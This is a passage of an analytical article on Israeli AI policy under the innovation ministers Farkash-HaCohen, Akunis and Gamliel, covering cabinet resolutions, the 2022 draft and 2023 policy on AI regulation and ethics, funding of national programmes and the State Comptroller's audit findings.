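# Israel's Innovation Ministry on AI under Ministers Farkash-HaCohen, Akunis and Gamliel, 2021–2026

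## How the Innovation Ministry came to lead AI policy

Israel's Ministry of Innovation, Science and Technology is responsible for science policy. It funds applied research, manages scientific ties with other countries and tries to bring science closer to the public. In August 2021 the government also gave its minister the job of leading civilian policy on artificial intelligence (Decision 212). Orit Farkash-HaCohen, Ofir Akunis and Gila Gamliel have held the post since then. The ministry published a draft policy on AI regulation and ethics in 2022 and adopted the final version in 2023. In September 2025 the government decided to set up a National AI Directorate in the Prime Minister's Office, and the lead on AI policy began to move there.

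### A small ministry in a coalition system

The ministry dates from 1982 and has changed its name several times, gaining and losing responsibility for culture, sport and space. It took its present name on 19 July 2021, two weeks before Resolution 212. The cabinet decision that renamed it also gave it responsibility for the Israel Innovation Authority, which had been under the Economy Ministry, according to the State Comptroller of Israel's special audit of the country's preparations for AI, *ההיערכות הלאומית בתחום הבינה המלאכותית* (2024). The Authority is the public agency that funds industrial research and development. It is independent by statute, so the minister became responsible for its field without gaining the power to command it.

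The ministry has a small budget. Universities get their funding from the Planning and Budgeting Committee, companies from the Innovation Authority, and military researchers from a directorate in the Defence Ministry. The ministry fills the gap between these funders by paying for research in national priority areas that might one day have a use.

Who runs the Innovation Ministry depends on coalition bargaining. No party has ever won a majority in the Knesset, Israel's 120-seat parliament, so parties trade ministries for support in written agreements. A minister can therefore lose a post for reasons unrelated to their work. During the talks of December 2026, the Jerusalem Post's *Gadi Eisenkot secures coalition agreement with Bennett's B'Yachad party* listed the Foreign and Finance ministries as what B'Yachad would get in return for joining Gadi Eisenkot. i24NEWS's *Eisenkot seals 'Change Bloc'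 coalition pacts as emerging cabinet lineup takes shape* (2026) counted 48 seats for the alliance after its pacts, 13 short of a majority.

A minister's authority beyond the ministry's ordinary duties depends largely on government resolutions, which are decisions of the whole cabinet. The cabinet uses them to assign tasks, move fields of work between ministries and instruct the Finance Ministry to make money available. They are not laws, and a later cabinet can replace them with a new resolution or let them lapse.

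| Minister | Party | Government | Start of term | End of term |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Orit Farkash-HaCohen | Blue and White | 36th (Bennett, then Lapid) | 13 June 2021 | 29 December 2022 |
| Ofir Akunis | Likud | 37th (Netanyahu) | 29 December 2022 | 18 March 2024 |
| Gila Gamliel | Likud | 37th (Netanyahu) | 18 March 2024 | In office in early December 2026 |

Akunis had already run the ministry, under its earlier name, from August 2015 to May 2020. Gamliel's term was close to its end as of early December 2026. Israel National News' *Who is threatening Gila Gamliel?* (2026) still called her science minister in mid-November. On 6 December, Eisenkot told the president that he had formed a government, but he had not yet won the Knesset's vote of confidence, according to Globes' *Eisenkot tells President Herzog he has formed a gov't* (2026).

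### Two plans before 2021

The idea of a national AI plan came from the Prime Minister's Office, not from the science ministry. Benjamin Netanyahu held a discussion about it in February 2018. In May the head of the National Security Council, which advises the prime minister, appointed two Tel Aviv University professors to draw up a plan. They were Isaac Ben-Israel, a retired general who had led the task force behind Israel's cyber policy, and Eviatar Matania, the first head of the National Cyber Directorate. According to *Harnessing Innovation* (Ben-Israel, Matania and Friedman, 2020), hundreds of experts volunteered for their National Initiative for Secured Intelligent Systems, in 15 working groups.

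The goal was to put Israel among the world's top five countries in AI and related technologies within five years. The programme was to cost NIS 10 billion (new Israeli shekels) for 2021 to 2025, or NIS 2 billion a year. Half would come from existing civilian research budgets, which then totalled about NIS 10 billion a year, and half would be new money. A dedicated administration in the Prime Minister's Office would run the programme.

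The cabinet never discussed the plan. Netanyahu saw a draft in May 2019, but that month his office's legal advisers ruled that the work could not continue under its auspices, because of legal problems in approving the many people involved. The National Security Council let the professors finish it as a private academic project with non-binding recommendations, which the Council was to turn into a proposal for the government. Meanwhile, Israel held repeated elections. Globes' *Israel's national AI plan unveiled* described parts of the draft and gave the submission date as January 2020, "if there is a government at that time". The report came out in September 2020.

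Ben-Israel and Matania blamed the delay on the long election period, when the government could not fund anything new, and on the pandemic. But the State Comptroller found that the head of the National Security Council should have taken the recommendations to the cabinet regardless of administrative difficulties.

A second plan came from the TELEM forum, a voluntary arrangement set up in 1997 through which Israel's main research funders pool money for infrastructure too large for any one of them. Its members are the Innovation Authority, the Planning and Budgeting Committee, the Defence Ministry's research directorate, the Finance Ministry and the science ministry. In February 2020 the forum's chairman appointed a committee under Orna Berry, a former chief scientist of the Economy Ministry, to examine whether the state should step in to speed up AI.

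Berry's committee answered yes in December 2020. Its English summary, published by the TELEM Forum (2023), describes a country with strong researchers and companies but poor computing facilities, too few academics in the core of the field, bad access to data and no clear government strategy. The remedy would cost NIS 5.26 billion, or about $1.6 billion at the time:

- about NIS 1.90 billion for national infrastructure, chiefly a supercomputer and cloud services
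- about NIS 1.15 billion for universities
- about NIS 1.09 billion for industry
- about NIS 1.08 billion for defence

The details included around 1,000 scholarships a year for research students, worth NIS 100,000 each, and the development of language-processing tools for Hebrew and Arabic. Existing tools worked far better in English.

This plan faced the same political obstacle. Israel had no approved state budget for 2020, let alone 2021, and Orbach (2020) reported in *Israel launches national AI program, but lack of budget threatens its implementation* that the programme would have to start small. Unlike Ben-Israel and Matania, the funders could begin with the most urgent items. Hayadan, an Israeli science news site, put this first round at over half a billion shekels. The committee called it a "first pulse", limited to supercomputing, language processing and part of the academic programme,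 with the rest to follow.

Years later, Globes' *Draft national AI plan calls for spending NIS 25b* reported that Ben-Israel's plan had "completely melted away", while the government had adopted part of Berry's and carried it out badly. The difference probably had more to do with who sponsored each plan than with what was in it. Ben-Israel and Matania needed a functioning cabinet to create a new administration and redirect budgets that others controlled, while Berry's committee reported to the bodies that would do the spending.

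### What Resolution 212 gave the minister

A new government under Naftali Bennett took office on 13 June 2021, with Farkash-HaCohen as science minister. Her first step on AI was an agreement with the finance minister, Avigdor Liberman, which The Jerusalem Post reported in *Government agrees to formulate national AI plan*. The two ministers agreed to draw up the plan ahead of the next two-year budget. On 1 August the cabinet passed Resolution 212, a broad decision on the high-tech sector whose sixth section covered AI.

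The Israeli government's English translation of that section assigns the minister five areas of policy:

- Regulation. The ministry leads this work within a team drawn from several ministries, and the stated aim is an environment that allows AI to develop.
- Information and data policy. This concerns the terms on which researchers, companies and public bodies can use data. Berry's committee had wanted the government to put a single body, such as the Central Bureau of Statistics, in charge of access to data for research.
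- Ethics. The minister is to take account of internationally accepted principles, with those that the OECD, a group of mostly wealthy democracies, agreed in 2019 as the example.
- Civilian international cooperation. The minister represents Israel in civilian forums on AI, including the OECD's ministerial meetings, and protects its interests there.
- Use of AI in the civilian public sector. The ministry has to work out its recommendations here together with the National Digital Directorate, the body for digital government.

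The minister could take on other subjects only if every member of the inter-ministerial team agreed. The ministry's director general was to head the team, which included the Prime Minister's Office, the Defence and Finance ministries and the Innovation Authority. The cabinet gave the team 180 days, until late January 2022, to submit recommendations. It also asked the minister to formulate a national plan and report on progress once a year.

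A separate part of the section approved the first phase of the TELEM plan, for 2021 to 2023, and required the Finance Ministry to allow up to NIS 550 million in commitments for it. That is about a tenth of the five-year budget Berry's committee had requested. Some later accounts give a higher figure. The Institute for National Security Studies, a think tank in Tel Aviv, credits Resolution 212 with a programme of roughly NIS 1 billion, which INSS (2025) dates to 2021–2027, but this total includes a second phase that the next government approved in February 2023.

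Little of the first-phase money was for the areas the minister led. The English abstract of the audit, the State Comptroller of Israel's *Artificial Intelligence* (2024), lists NIS 270 million for high-performance computing, NIS 180 million for Hebrew and Arabic language processing and NIS 62 million for training and recruiting people. These come to NIS 512 million, which leaves less than a tenth of the total for everything else, including regulation.

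### What stayed with other bodies

The cabinet explicitly stated that the team's work would not reduce the Defence Ministry's powers, so military AI lay outside the minister's remit from the start. The Defence Ministry's research directorate, however, also took on civilian projects under the TELEM plan. It was responsible for a Hebrew and Arabic language model and for computing infrastructure to train large models.

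The Innovation Authority also kept its independence, so it could still choose which industrial projects to fund, and it handled computing for scientific use. Universities and the Ministry of Education kept their independence too, and the cabinet could only ask the Planning and Budgeting Committee to consider taking part. The Finance Ministry controlled the budget.

The National Digital Directorate, now the National Digital Agency, had its own claim on AI in government offices because it already ran the digital services that any AI tool would need. Israel Defense's *Artificial Intelligence and the Israeli government's Data revolution* quotes the directorate's chief executive, Shira Lev Ami, describing AI as a luxury penthouse on top of a building made of data and digital services.

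The team's open-ended list of members does not name the Justice Ministry, but Justice Ministry lawyers became the Innovation Ministry's closest partners on regulation. The Israel Tech Policy Institute's *Israel's New AI Policy* describes the text behind the 2022 draft as a professional document by the Justice Ministry.

The minister had a mandate to lead, but others had the budgets and staff to carry out the work. The State Comptroller later criticised the structure for carrying out the national programme because it was voluntary and had no budgetary authority, and because no single body answered for the programme as a whole. To fix this, Farkash-HaCohen and the head of the National Security Council had agreed that her ministry should have overall responsibility for managing the programme and coordinating the government's work on it, but the auditors found that nobody had put the agreement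 into effect.

### Sectoral and soft regulation

The ministry uses two terms in everything it has written about AI rules. Sectoral regulation means leaving the rules for AI to each field's existing regulator, such as in health, banking or transport, instead of passing one general AI law. Soft regulation means relying on tools that are not legally binding, such as ethical principles, voluntary standards and official guidance.

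Both ideas predate the three ministers' work on AI. According to Ben-Israel and colleagues, the National Initiative's working group on ethics weighed a central AI regulator against sectoral ones. A central body could keep policy consistent, but any mistake it made would affect the whole economy and might deter innovation. Sectoral regulators could experiment more, but rules would differ between fields. The group also recommended regulatory sandboxes, which are supervised trials of new technology under controlled conditions.

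It held that standards and self-regulation were enough for low-risk uses, but that high-risk uses needed legislation together with self-regulation in advance.

The main worry about the soft approach is that it depends on regulators having expertise, money and some reason to act on advice they are free to ignore. The Israel Tech Policy Institute also suspects that the government chose it partly out of necessity, since Israel finds it hard to pass technology laws quickly. The government had been trying to amend the privacy law since 2011 and had managed only narrow changes.

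### Reading the evidence

Most of the three ministers' known statements about AI come from press releases, which news sites often reprint with few changes. These quotations are good evidence of what a minister wanted the public to hear, but weak evidence of what the minister thought and even weaker evidence of what the ministry later did.

Officials wrote the policy papers. Hayadan's report on the 2022 launch of the national plan says that an inter-ministerial team under the ministry's director general drew it up, with Farkash-HaCohen as the minister in charge. Hayadan's *Israel adopts international principles for innovation and responsible use of artificial intelligence* names the ministry and the Justice Ministry's legislation department as the publishers of the 2023 policy. Continuity between one minister's paper and the next may therefore reflect the work of the same civil servants rather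 than agreement between politicians.

Reports by auditors and parliamentary researchers offer a check on this account, but they have limits. *National strategies and programs for artificial intelligence* (Goldschmidt, 2024), written for the Knesset's research centre, is careful and neutral in tone, but Farkash-HaCohen requested it when she chaired a Knesset subcommittee on AI, and it covers her own draft. The State Comptroller's abstract gives some inconsistent dates, placing the agreement with the National Security Council in 2021 in one passage and in July 2022 in another. The auditors worked between June 2023 and March 2024, so their findings on the ministry stop at about the time Gamliel arrived.

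## Orit Farkash-HaCohen: the national AI plan and the 2022 draft

Farkash-HaCohen, a lawyer, had once run Israel's electricity regulator. In July 2021 she told the head of the National Security Council that AI was an essential part of her ministry's work and that she wanted to lead AI policy nationally, according to the State Comptroller. The Council already favoured her ministry because it saw scientific ability as Israel's main strength in AI, and Resolution 212 followed within weeks.

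Farkash-HaCohen argued for AI on economic grounds from the start. She called it "the infrastructure for the future of Israeli science and hi-tech", according to a news item on Israel Desks. The item also put the AI market's growth at about 20% a year.

The ministry only set up its full inter-ministerial team in February 2022, after the cabinet's deadline for recommendations had passed. The team then worked for about four months. In June the head of the National Security Council told the ministry that Israel was behind many other countries, and promised that he and the director general of the Prime Minister's Office would help the ministry find funding.

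### The plan of July 2022

Farkash-HaCohen presented the main points of the plan at a conference in Tel Aviv on 18 July 2022. The Knesset had dissolved itself on 30 June, and an election was due on 1 November.

Hayadan reported three goals, each with its own measures:

- Research, people and infrastructure. The plan would double the number of AI researchers at universities, train more graduate students, build a supercomputer and develop language tools for Hebrew and Arabic.
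- Industry. Companies would run joint projects with the government and get access to open "information assets", meaning data that they could reuse to build products.
- Government. Ministries would carry out AI projects to improve public services, with training for staff and a shared pool of experts.

The plan also promised an AI guide for regulators, tools for managing risk and a centre for AI knowledge and standards.

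Much of the first goal came from Orna Berry's committee, but the emphasis on government did not, since the committee had not dealt with national projects to improve services for citizens. The ministry's director general, Hila Hadad-Hamelnik, justified this emphasis by saying that regulators who develop technology themselves are more committed and creative. Shira Lev Ami of the National Digital Agency was more cautious, telling the conference that the government's main challenge was still its data rather than AI, Israel Defense reported.

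Farkash-HaCohen justified the plan by calling AI critical to Israeli high-tech's position in the world. She said Israel was behind in the global race and that international rankings ranked it low for national strategy and government investment. The Tortoise index, which compares countries on AI, supports her claim about strategy. It placed Israel fifth overall in 2020 and 2021, but only 47th out of 62 for government strategy in 2023.

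### Who was to pay

The plan came to about NIS 2 billion, roughly two-fifths of what Berry's committee had requested. No one had approved this sum. Hadad-Hamelnik later told the State Comptroller that the ministry had estimated it together with the Finance Ministry, the Innovation Authority and others. The ministry had also shown the plan to the National Security Council and the finance minister, but the Knesset dissolved before they could agree on a final budget.

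Isaac Ben-Israel, who had led the earlier National Initiative, gave a lower figure. He said in Ynetnews' *Israel's AI sector falling behind due to political instability, experts* that Finance Minister Avigdor Liberman had been prepared to put NIS 1 billion for AI into the budget before the government fell. If both accounts are right, about half of the plan had no funding source even before the election.

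The cabinet had approved money only for the first phase of the TELEM plan, up to NIS 550 million. Under the English text of *Government Resolution No. 212* (2023), the forum's members were to pool this money, and industry was to add its own resources. It is unclear whether the NIS 2 billion included this phase. By the end of 2023, the funders had signed agreements for only about NIS 220 million, or 40% of the approved money, according to the State Comptroller.

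### When the 2022 draft came out

The ministry's second major document was its 2022 draft policy on regulation and ethics, *מדיניות רגולציה ואתיקה בתחום הבינה המלאכותית בישראל*. Farkash-HaCohen's opening letter is dated 30 October 2022, two days before the election, but *Israel's Policy on Artificial Intelligence*, the ministry's English text of the 2023 policy, dates the draft to 17 November.

The earlier date is more reliable because it is on the document itself and people who responded to the consultation used it at the time. The November date may refer to a later announcement.

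Farkash-HaCohen wrote that she intended to adopt the principles as government policy once the public had commented. After the election, the decision was no longer likely to be hers.

### Regulation without a general AI law

The draft consists of nine pages containing the minister's letter and principles, followed by a professional annex of about a hundred pages. In the annex, officials from the Innovation and Justice ministries survey Israeli law, foreign regulation and the problems that AI raises.

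The most important decision in the draft was not to propose a general AI law "at this stage". The draft allows for revisiting that decision as the technology matures. Its reasons for waiting are that AI changes faster than legislation, that its uses differ greatly in how much harm they can do, and that rules unique to Israel could keep foreign products out.

The 2022 draft proposed regulating AI sector by sector. Each regulator would start by mapping how the organisations it supervises use AI and what could go wrong. Existing contract, tort, consumer and privacy law can all apply to AI and might already cover some of the problems. If there was a concrete need for new rules, the regulator would match them to the risk of the particular use and keep them as close as possible to those of other developed countries. Where suitable, it would use soft regulation or a regulatory sandbox.

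The draft proposed two ways to keep regulators consistent. One was a voluntary common tool for assessing risk, which a team led by the ministry would develop with regulators and industry. The other was a knowledge and coordination centre inside the ministry, supported by the Justice Ministry. The centre would advise regulators but could not give them orders. It would also run two forums, one for regulators and one for companies, academics, civil society and the public.

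The draft's policies applied to AI in the private sector. It included no comparable policy for the government's own use of AI, although the July plan had included a promise to spread AI through the ministries.

### The six ethical principles

The draft based its ethical principles on the OECD's. The OECD has five. The Israeli draft has six, because it treats equality as a separate principle:

1. Growth, sustainable development and Israeli leadership in innovation. Responsible use of trustworthy AI is a way to promote all of these, as well as social welfare.
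2. People at the centre. Anyone developing or using AI must respect the rule of law, fundamental rights and public interests, especially human dignity and privacy.
3. Equality and the prevention of wrongful discrimination. Developers and users should consider the need for equality and diversity, and the risk that a system will be biased against individuals or groups.
4. Transparency and explainability. They should consider the need to tell people when AI is involved and to explain its decisions, depending on how much is at stake and what is technically possible.
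5. Reliability, robustness, security and safety. Systems should work properly throughout their life, including when people misuse them in foreseeable ways, and developers should take reasonable steps to reduce the risks.
6. Accountability. Developers, operators and users are responsible for the proper functioning of a system and for following the other principles.

These principles have no legal force and, according to the annex, are not a tool for interpreting the law. Some of the wording is weak even for voluntary principles. For instance, people are only asked to take the need for equality and transparency into account.

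The first principle is also more nationalistic than the OECD principle it is based on. The lawyer Amir Cahane, who summarised the draft in English, noted that the principle combines the usual aim of AI for the common good with the strategic aim of leading the field.

### Growth or protection

Farkash-HaCohen called her approach "responsible innovation". In her letter she defined this as a balance between protecting individuals from the challenges of AI and promoting the technology, with a business environment that supports Israeli high-tech and research. She had used the same phrase in July, when she said her ministry was writing "regulation that enables artificial intelligence".

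She did write about risks in the letter, naming threats to privacy, cyberattacks and wrongful discrimination. She also raised the questions of who is liable for what an AI system does and when people have a right to an explanation. The annex goes into more detail, explaining, for example, how a system that uses people's postcodes can end up discriminating by ethnicity or class, because where people live often indicates both.

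These are mostly risks to people affected by AI systems' decisions, such as borrowers and job applicants. The letter and the summary of the annex do not discuss AI that helps people build weapons or AI that escapes human control. This is not very surprising for a document published a month before ChatGPT came out.

On balance, she put growth first. In her letter she mentioned protection before promotion, but under her policy companies could go ahead unless a regulator found a concrete need to stop them. She also wrote that the draft would improve Israel's international ranking in AI before adding that it would serve as a "compass" for the values behind the technology. Resolution 212 had already set this priority by making technological leadership the aim.

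### What respondents asked for

The Tachlith Institute, an Israeli policy think tank, responded to the draft jointly with the Federmann Cyber Security Research Center at the Hebrew University. Elad Gil and Tal Mimran, who wrote the response, agreed that Israel should not pass a general AI law, because it would hold local industry back too much, but they thought the draft offered little in its place. They called its regulatory policy an "eclectic menu" from which each regulator would choose differently, leaving some uses of AI with conflicting rules and others with none. They were especially worried about general-purpose systems, which do not belong to any one sector.

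Gil and Mimran's main proposal was a national regulator with binding powers. It would set policy for uses of AI that cut across industries, issue guidance to the sectoral regulators and hear complaints against their decisions. They modelled it on a 2018 draft law that would have given the National Cyber Directorate a similar role. They argued that the regulator would also help Israeli companies enter the European market, where the EU was preparing much stricter rules.

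They also wanted all regulators to use the same method for working out whether the law needs to change. They recommended one by the legal scholars Rebecca Crootof and BJ Ard, and gave the example of a machine that diagnoses patients from scans:

1. The regulator identifies what is uncertain. It may be unclear whether the rules on medical equipment cover the machine, whether applying them would serve their purpose, or whether the Health Ministry has the expertise and authority to decide.
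2. It chooses an initial response. Usually this means allowing the technology while learning more about it, but a serious known risk can justify restrictions or even a ban.
3. It resolves the uncertainty by extending existing law, writing new rules or creating a new system of regulation.

Gil and Mimran wanted stronger legal accountability soon for AI that affects fundamental rights. They pointed to social media, where governments had let companies use algorithms to filter what billions of people post. By the time lawmakers tried to step in, the platforms were so powerful and so much a part of the economy that they were hard to change.

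The case against waiting is strong, but their main proposal, a regulator with binding powers, would almost certainly have needed its own law. The cyber bill they took as a model was still pending after four years.

In its submission of 24 December 2022, the Israel Democracy Institute went further and called for legislation, arguing that voluntary principles work only when they suit a company's interests. A firm that sells credit scores wants its product to be reliable, but it may have little reason to check whether the product discriminates. The institute added that regulatory sandboxes attract companies by offering relief from binding rules, so companies have less reason to join one if there are few such rules.

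The institute also wanted Israel to adopt, at a minimum, the bans in the EU's draft AI Act, including those on social scoring by public authorities and on live biometric identification for law enforcement. The only exceptions would be for national security. It warned that without such bans, Israel could become a "backyard" where companies test tools that other countries prohibit. It also criticised the ministry's draft for leaving out the public sector, which also buys and uses AI.

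Cahane co-wrote that submission, so his separate critique is not independent of it. In the critique, he agreed that it was too early for an Israeli AI law but objected that the draft did nothing to prepare for one.

The final 2023 policy did not meet the main demands of either submission. The Ministry of Innovation, Science and Technology kept sectoral and soft regulation, and the coordination centre remained advisory.

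### What she left unfinished

When Farkash-HaCohen left office on 29 December 2022, the July plan had no budget of its own and the regulation policy was still a draft. The ministry had, however, hired consultants to help carry out the plan, set aside about NIS 1 million for an adviser to plan a national AI centre, and helped write guidelines for choosing AI projects in government.

The Innovation Authority later told the State Comptroller that the government bodies involved had serious disputes about some of the plan's goals and about who would pay for it. It said that the bodies legally responsible for carrying out many of the draft's recommendations and targets had not agreed to them. The early election was therefore probably not the only obstacle, although Hadad-Hamelnik's account might suggest it was. But the Authority was defending its own independence when it described these disputes,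 and it acknowledged that many chapters of the plan went into the second phase of the TELEM programme.

The Hebrew language model was also unfinished. Globes' *Israel AI Directorate unveils modest national plan* reports that the project was shelved after ChatGPT came out, having already cost millions of shekels. That account is incomplete, because the State Comptroller found that the Defence Ministry's research directorate signed a NIS 37 million contract for a Hebrew and Arabic model on 31 December 2023, more than a year after ChatGPT's release.

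The ministry sent the detailed plan to its partners and other government bodies in January 2023, after Ofir Akunis had become minister. But when Goldschmidt looked for the plan in June, while preparing a paper for the Knesset on generative AI, he found neither a full published version nor a clear total budget.

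## Ofir Akunis: adopting the policy and putting AI into government offices

Ofir Akunis returned to the ministry on 29 December 2022, a month after ChatGPT came out. He inherited an unfunded national plan and a draft policy on AI regulation that needed a minister's decision. He adopted the draft with few changes but did not carry out the plan. The main new AI programme he promoted was meant to get government offices to use the technology.

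### Resolution 173

On 24 February 2023 the cabinet passed Resolution 173, which extended the TELEM programme with up to NIS 500 million in commitments for 2023 to 2026. The resolution's English text, *Reinforcement of the technological leadership of the State of Israel* (Government of Israel, 2023), lists three uses for the money: research, industry and AI in the civilian public sector. Public-sector AI was new to the programme, and the cabinet put Akunis's ministry in charge of it. The ministry was to hold a competition for government AI projects, and the National Digital Directorate would help carry out the winning ones.

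The cabinet also ordered the ministry to set up the knowledge and coordination centre, with the Justice Ministry's economic law department as its legal adviser. In the 2022 draft, the centre's main job was to advise regulators, but the cabinet assigned it all five fields from Resolution 212, including data policy and international cooperation. The cabinet set no deadline for opening the centre and gave it no separate budget.

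The draft also proposed regulatory sandboxes. The cabinet assigned these to the Regulatory Authority in the Prime Minister's Office, asking it to run a fund for ministries that wanted to try out new technology.

In the same resolution, the cabinet noted Akunis's announcement that the inter-ministerial team behind the July 2022 plan had completed its work. In August 2024, however, the ministry told the State Comptroller that the team had never approved the plan, partly because of its milestones and timetable, and that the version sent out in January 2023 was not final. If both statements are true, the team finished its work without an approved plan.

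### The call for government projects

The ministry and the National Digital Directorate published their call for proposals on 16 August 2023. It was open to ministries and other public bodies, and Akunis wrote to all the other ministers asking them to encourage their staff to apply. The timetable in the Government of Israel's *Public call for applications to receive support for Government projects* (2023) gives the deadline as 15 November, but the top of the same page gives 16 November.

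Hayadan listed three tracks:

- small projects, with up to NIS 3 million each and a year to develop them
- medium projects, with up to NIS 9 million each and three years
- planning grants of up to NIS 500,000 over six months, for promising ideas that were not ready to build

The call had a budget of NIS 120 million, The Jerusalem Post reported. Winners had to contribute some of their own money and remained responsible for building and maintaining their systems. In return they got technical advice, training and legal guidance. A steering committee headed by the Innovation Ministry could take money back from projects that fell behind.

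Akunis argued for the programme mostly on administrative grounds. He told The Jerusalem Post that it would help with the government's daily work, but that its main purpose was "better services to our citizens", and added, "We want to reduce internal and external bureaucracy." He also called AI's potential effect on the economy enormous, but put less emphasis on Israel's place in the global race than Farkash-HaCohen had.

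The call drew 33 proposals, of which nine won funding, according to the Israel Innovation Authority's *National Program for Artificial Intelligence* (2025). The winners were originally due to be announced by 18 December 2023 and to start in January, but they were not selected until March 2024, the month Akunis left. The war that followed Hamas's attack on 7 October, five weeks before the call's deadline, may explain some of the delay.

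Even if all nine projects had been medium projects and received the maximum, they would have cost NIS 81 million, about two-thirds of the NIS 120 million budget. Akunis had expected the first results during 2024, but this was optimistic once the selection had slipped to March, since even a small project could take a year.

The Innovation Authority says the first call was a success and helped the organisers work out procedures for two more annual rounds. That is a reasonable claim about the selection process, but it does not show that any public service improved.

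### Netanyahu's other idea

Akunis said that Prime Minister Benjamin Netanyahu was "fully behind the project". But The Jerusalem Post reported that Netanyahu was looking into a National AI Directorate, similar to the National Cyber Directorate, which might take over some of the ministry's responsibilities.

Akunis's and Netanyahu's aims were compatible but very different in scale. Akunis wanted ministries to apply existing AI tools to their own work, while Netanyahu was considering a central body for the whole field, much like the one Ben-Israel and Matania had proposed. Ben-Israel still favoured such a body in April 2024, when he told the State Comptroller that it should sit in the Prime Minister's Office and control about half the budget his plan had called for.

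The Times of Israel's *Israel allocates NIS 30m to fund projects for AI applications* reports that AI entrepreneurs wanted a long-term strategy, more research funding and cheap computing power. It says the government was more focused on its judicial overhaul, a disputed plan to limit the power of the courts. Akunis's call could create some business for AI companies, but it did not address these requests.

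### The 2023 policy

Akunis endorsed the policy on regulation and ethics on 13 December 2023, according to IAPP's *Proactive caution*. The ministry announced it four days later. In the press release, which Hayadan published, the ministry named seven challenges:

1. Discrimination
2. Human involvement in decisions
3. Explainability
4. Disclosure that AI is in use
5. Reliability, robustness, security and safety
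6. Responsibility for what a system does
7. Privacy

The Ministry of Innovation, Science and Technology also mentions intellectual property in its English summary.

The policy divides the work among three tiers. Each regulator maps how organisations in its field use AI, the risks and possible responses. The knowledge and coordination centre helps the regulators and keeps their approaches consistent. A steering committee above the centre recommends a national AI strategy to the minister, periodically checks whether the policy needs to change and advises on the centre's yearly work plan.

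Most of this comes from Farkash-HaCohen's draft:

| | 2022 draft | 2023 policy |
|---|---|---|
| General AI law | None at this stage | None at this stage |
| Who regulates | The existing regulator of each field | The same |
| Preferred tools | Soft regulation and sandboxes, matched to the risk | The same |
| Foreign rules | Stay close to other developed countries | The same |
| Ethical principles | Six, based on the OECD's | The same in substance |
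| Sector covered | Private | Private |
| Knowledge and coordination centre | Advises regulators and runs two forums | Also covers data policy, international cooperation and public-sector use |
| Steering committee | Not among the draft's main proposals | Recommends strategy and reviews the policy |
| Status | Open to public comment | Adopted by the minister, but not by the cabinet |

The law firm AYR wrote in *A final version has been published of the Israeli Government's document* (2023) that the final version contained "concrete and important additions" that gave a wider view of the issue. Goldschmidt, however, told the Knesset that it was largely the same as the draft published in October 2022. A comparison of the two versions supports Goldschmidt on the approach to regulation. The additions mainly concern who would coordinate the work, and the centre's wider remit came from Resolution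 173.

When he adopted the policy, Akunis said that AI was already improving people's lives in fields such as medicine, agriculture and education, but that "along with the many benefits, there are also many risks". He wanted to address these risks by keeping people at the centre of decision-making and following ethical principles that protect dignity, privacy and equality. Like Farkash-HaCohen, he called this "responsible innovation", and he said it would strengthen Israel's position as a technological leader.

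Meir Levin, the deputy attorney general for economic law, repeated the draft's warning that going ahead of other countries could keep new products out of Israel, and added that it could hold back local industry.

Akunis also promised to seek a cabinet decision adopting the policy and directing regulators to follow it. Most regulators do not answer to the innovation minister, so without such a decision the policy was only advice from his ministry to the others.

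The policy also covered AI in private companies but not in government offices, the area where Akunis was most active. When his ministry selected AI projects for those offices, Resolution 173 required it to consult the deputy attorney general on legal questions, including privacy and equality. This gave the projects some protection, but a general guide to responsible AI use in the public sector had still not been written in April 2025, according to the Israel Innovation Authority.

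### Bletchley and severe risks

Six weeks before Akunis adopted the policy, Israel took part in the first international AI safety summit, held at Bletchley Park in England on 1 and 2 November 2023. Israel is listed in the UK Government's *The Bletchley Declaration by Countries Attending the AI Safety Summit* (2023).

The declaration covers bias and privacy, but its main subject is the most capable general-purpose models. The countries warned of "serious, even catastrophic, harm" from these models, whether people misuse them or developers fail to control them. They were especially worried about cybersecurity and biotechnology. They agreed to build a shared scientific understanding of the risks and to develop policies based on those risks, including better ways to test models. The text has no enforcement mechanism and allows each country to choose its own approach and favour innovation.

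Israel had endorsed a warning about catastrophic harm, but Akunis did not mention this kind of risk in his statements on the call for projects or on the 2023 policy, the country's first on AI. When he spoke of "many risks" in December, the safeguards he named were for individual rights. The press release includes safety among the seven challenges, but in the sense of systems that work reliably and without unreasonable danger.

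Officials may have been looking further ahead than the minister's statements suggest. Goldschmidt lists generative AI, the race for advanced chips and technology with both civilian and military uses among the government's policy topics for 2023 and 2024.

### What the State Comptroller found

The State Comptroller's report of November 2024 is the best check on Akunis's record. The audit ran from June 2023 to March 2024, almost entirely within his term, but it also covered events going back to 2018, so not every failure it found was his.

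The State Comptroller's main criticism of the ministry concerns Akunis's term. It found that after the change of government the ministry "did not comply" with the cabinet's decision that it should promote and lead the field of AI. The ministry worked on a few specific topics, but the July 2022 plan was not carried out.

The ministry's replies changed over time:

- In September 2023 it said that Israel had no approved national plan and that the government was a decade behind where it should have been, in both budget and activity. It called the July 2022 plan an internal document that nobody had carried out. Yet only a month earlier, the call for projects had presented the January 2023 version as the national plan.
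- In March 2024 it said it was promoting only the areas the cabinet had assigned to it: ethics and regulation, international cooperation, and the use of AI in government. It thought it could lead the whole field, but said that any body with that job would need the resources to do it.
- In August and October 2024, under Gila Gamliel, it said it was working on a new national plan and had set up an AI division.

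The March reply is only partly convincing. Resolution 212 did limit the minister to certain areas, but it also called for a national plan, and the ministry's list left out data policy.

The Finance Ministry told the auditors that it did not recognise the Innovation Ministry's plan, although Farkash-HaCohen's director general had said the Finance Ministry helped estimate the plan's cost. The Finance Ministry's budget division also argued that the problem was how slowly the funders were spending, not how much money they had.

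The figures for the first phase of the TELEM programme, which ended in December 2023, support the budget division's point:

| Area | Approved (NIS million) | Committed or spent by end of 2023 (NIS million) | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| High-performance computing | 270 | 30 | 11% |
| Hebrew and Arabic language processing | 180 | 138 | 76% |
| Training and recruiting people | 62 | 34 | 55% |
| Whole first phase | 550 | 220 | 40% |

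The share for language processing includes the Defence Ministry's last-minute NIS 37 million contract for a language model. Without that contract, the share would be 56%.

Computing was the largest item and the furthest behind. The funders first planned to build a supercomputer but worried that it would be out of date within a few years. In February 2023 they split the project into three parts: infrastructure for training large models, computing for scientific research, and a laboratory for start-ups working on new computing technology. The Defence Ministry's directorate was responsible for the training infrastructure but did not deliver it, blaming a lack of suitable offers in 2023 and a sharp rise in the hardware needed. In February 2024, during the war, the funders transferred that job to the Innovation Authority.

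Akunis deserves only limited blame for these figures. The phase began under Farkash-HaCohen, and other bodies ran its largest projects. His ministry failed to coordinate them, although this would have been difficult without control over their budgets.

### Rankings, regulation and the Knesset's comparison

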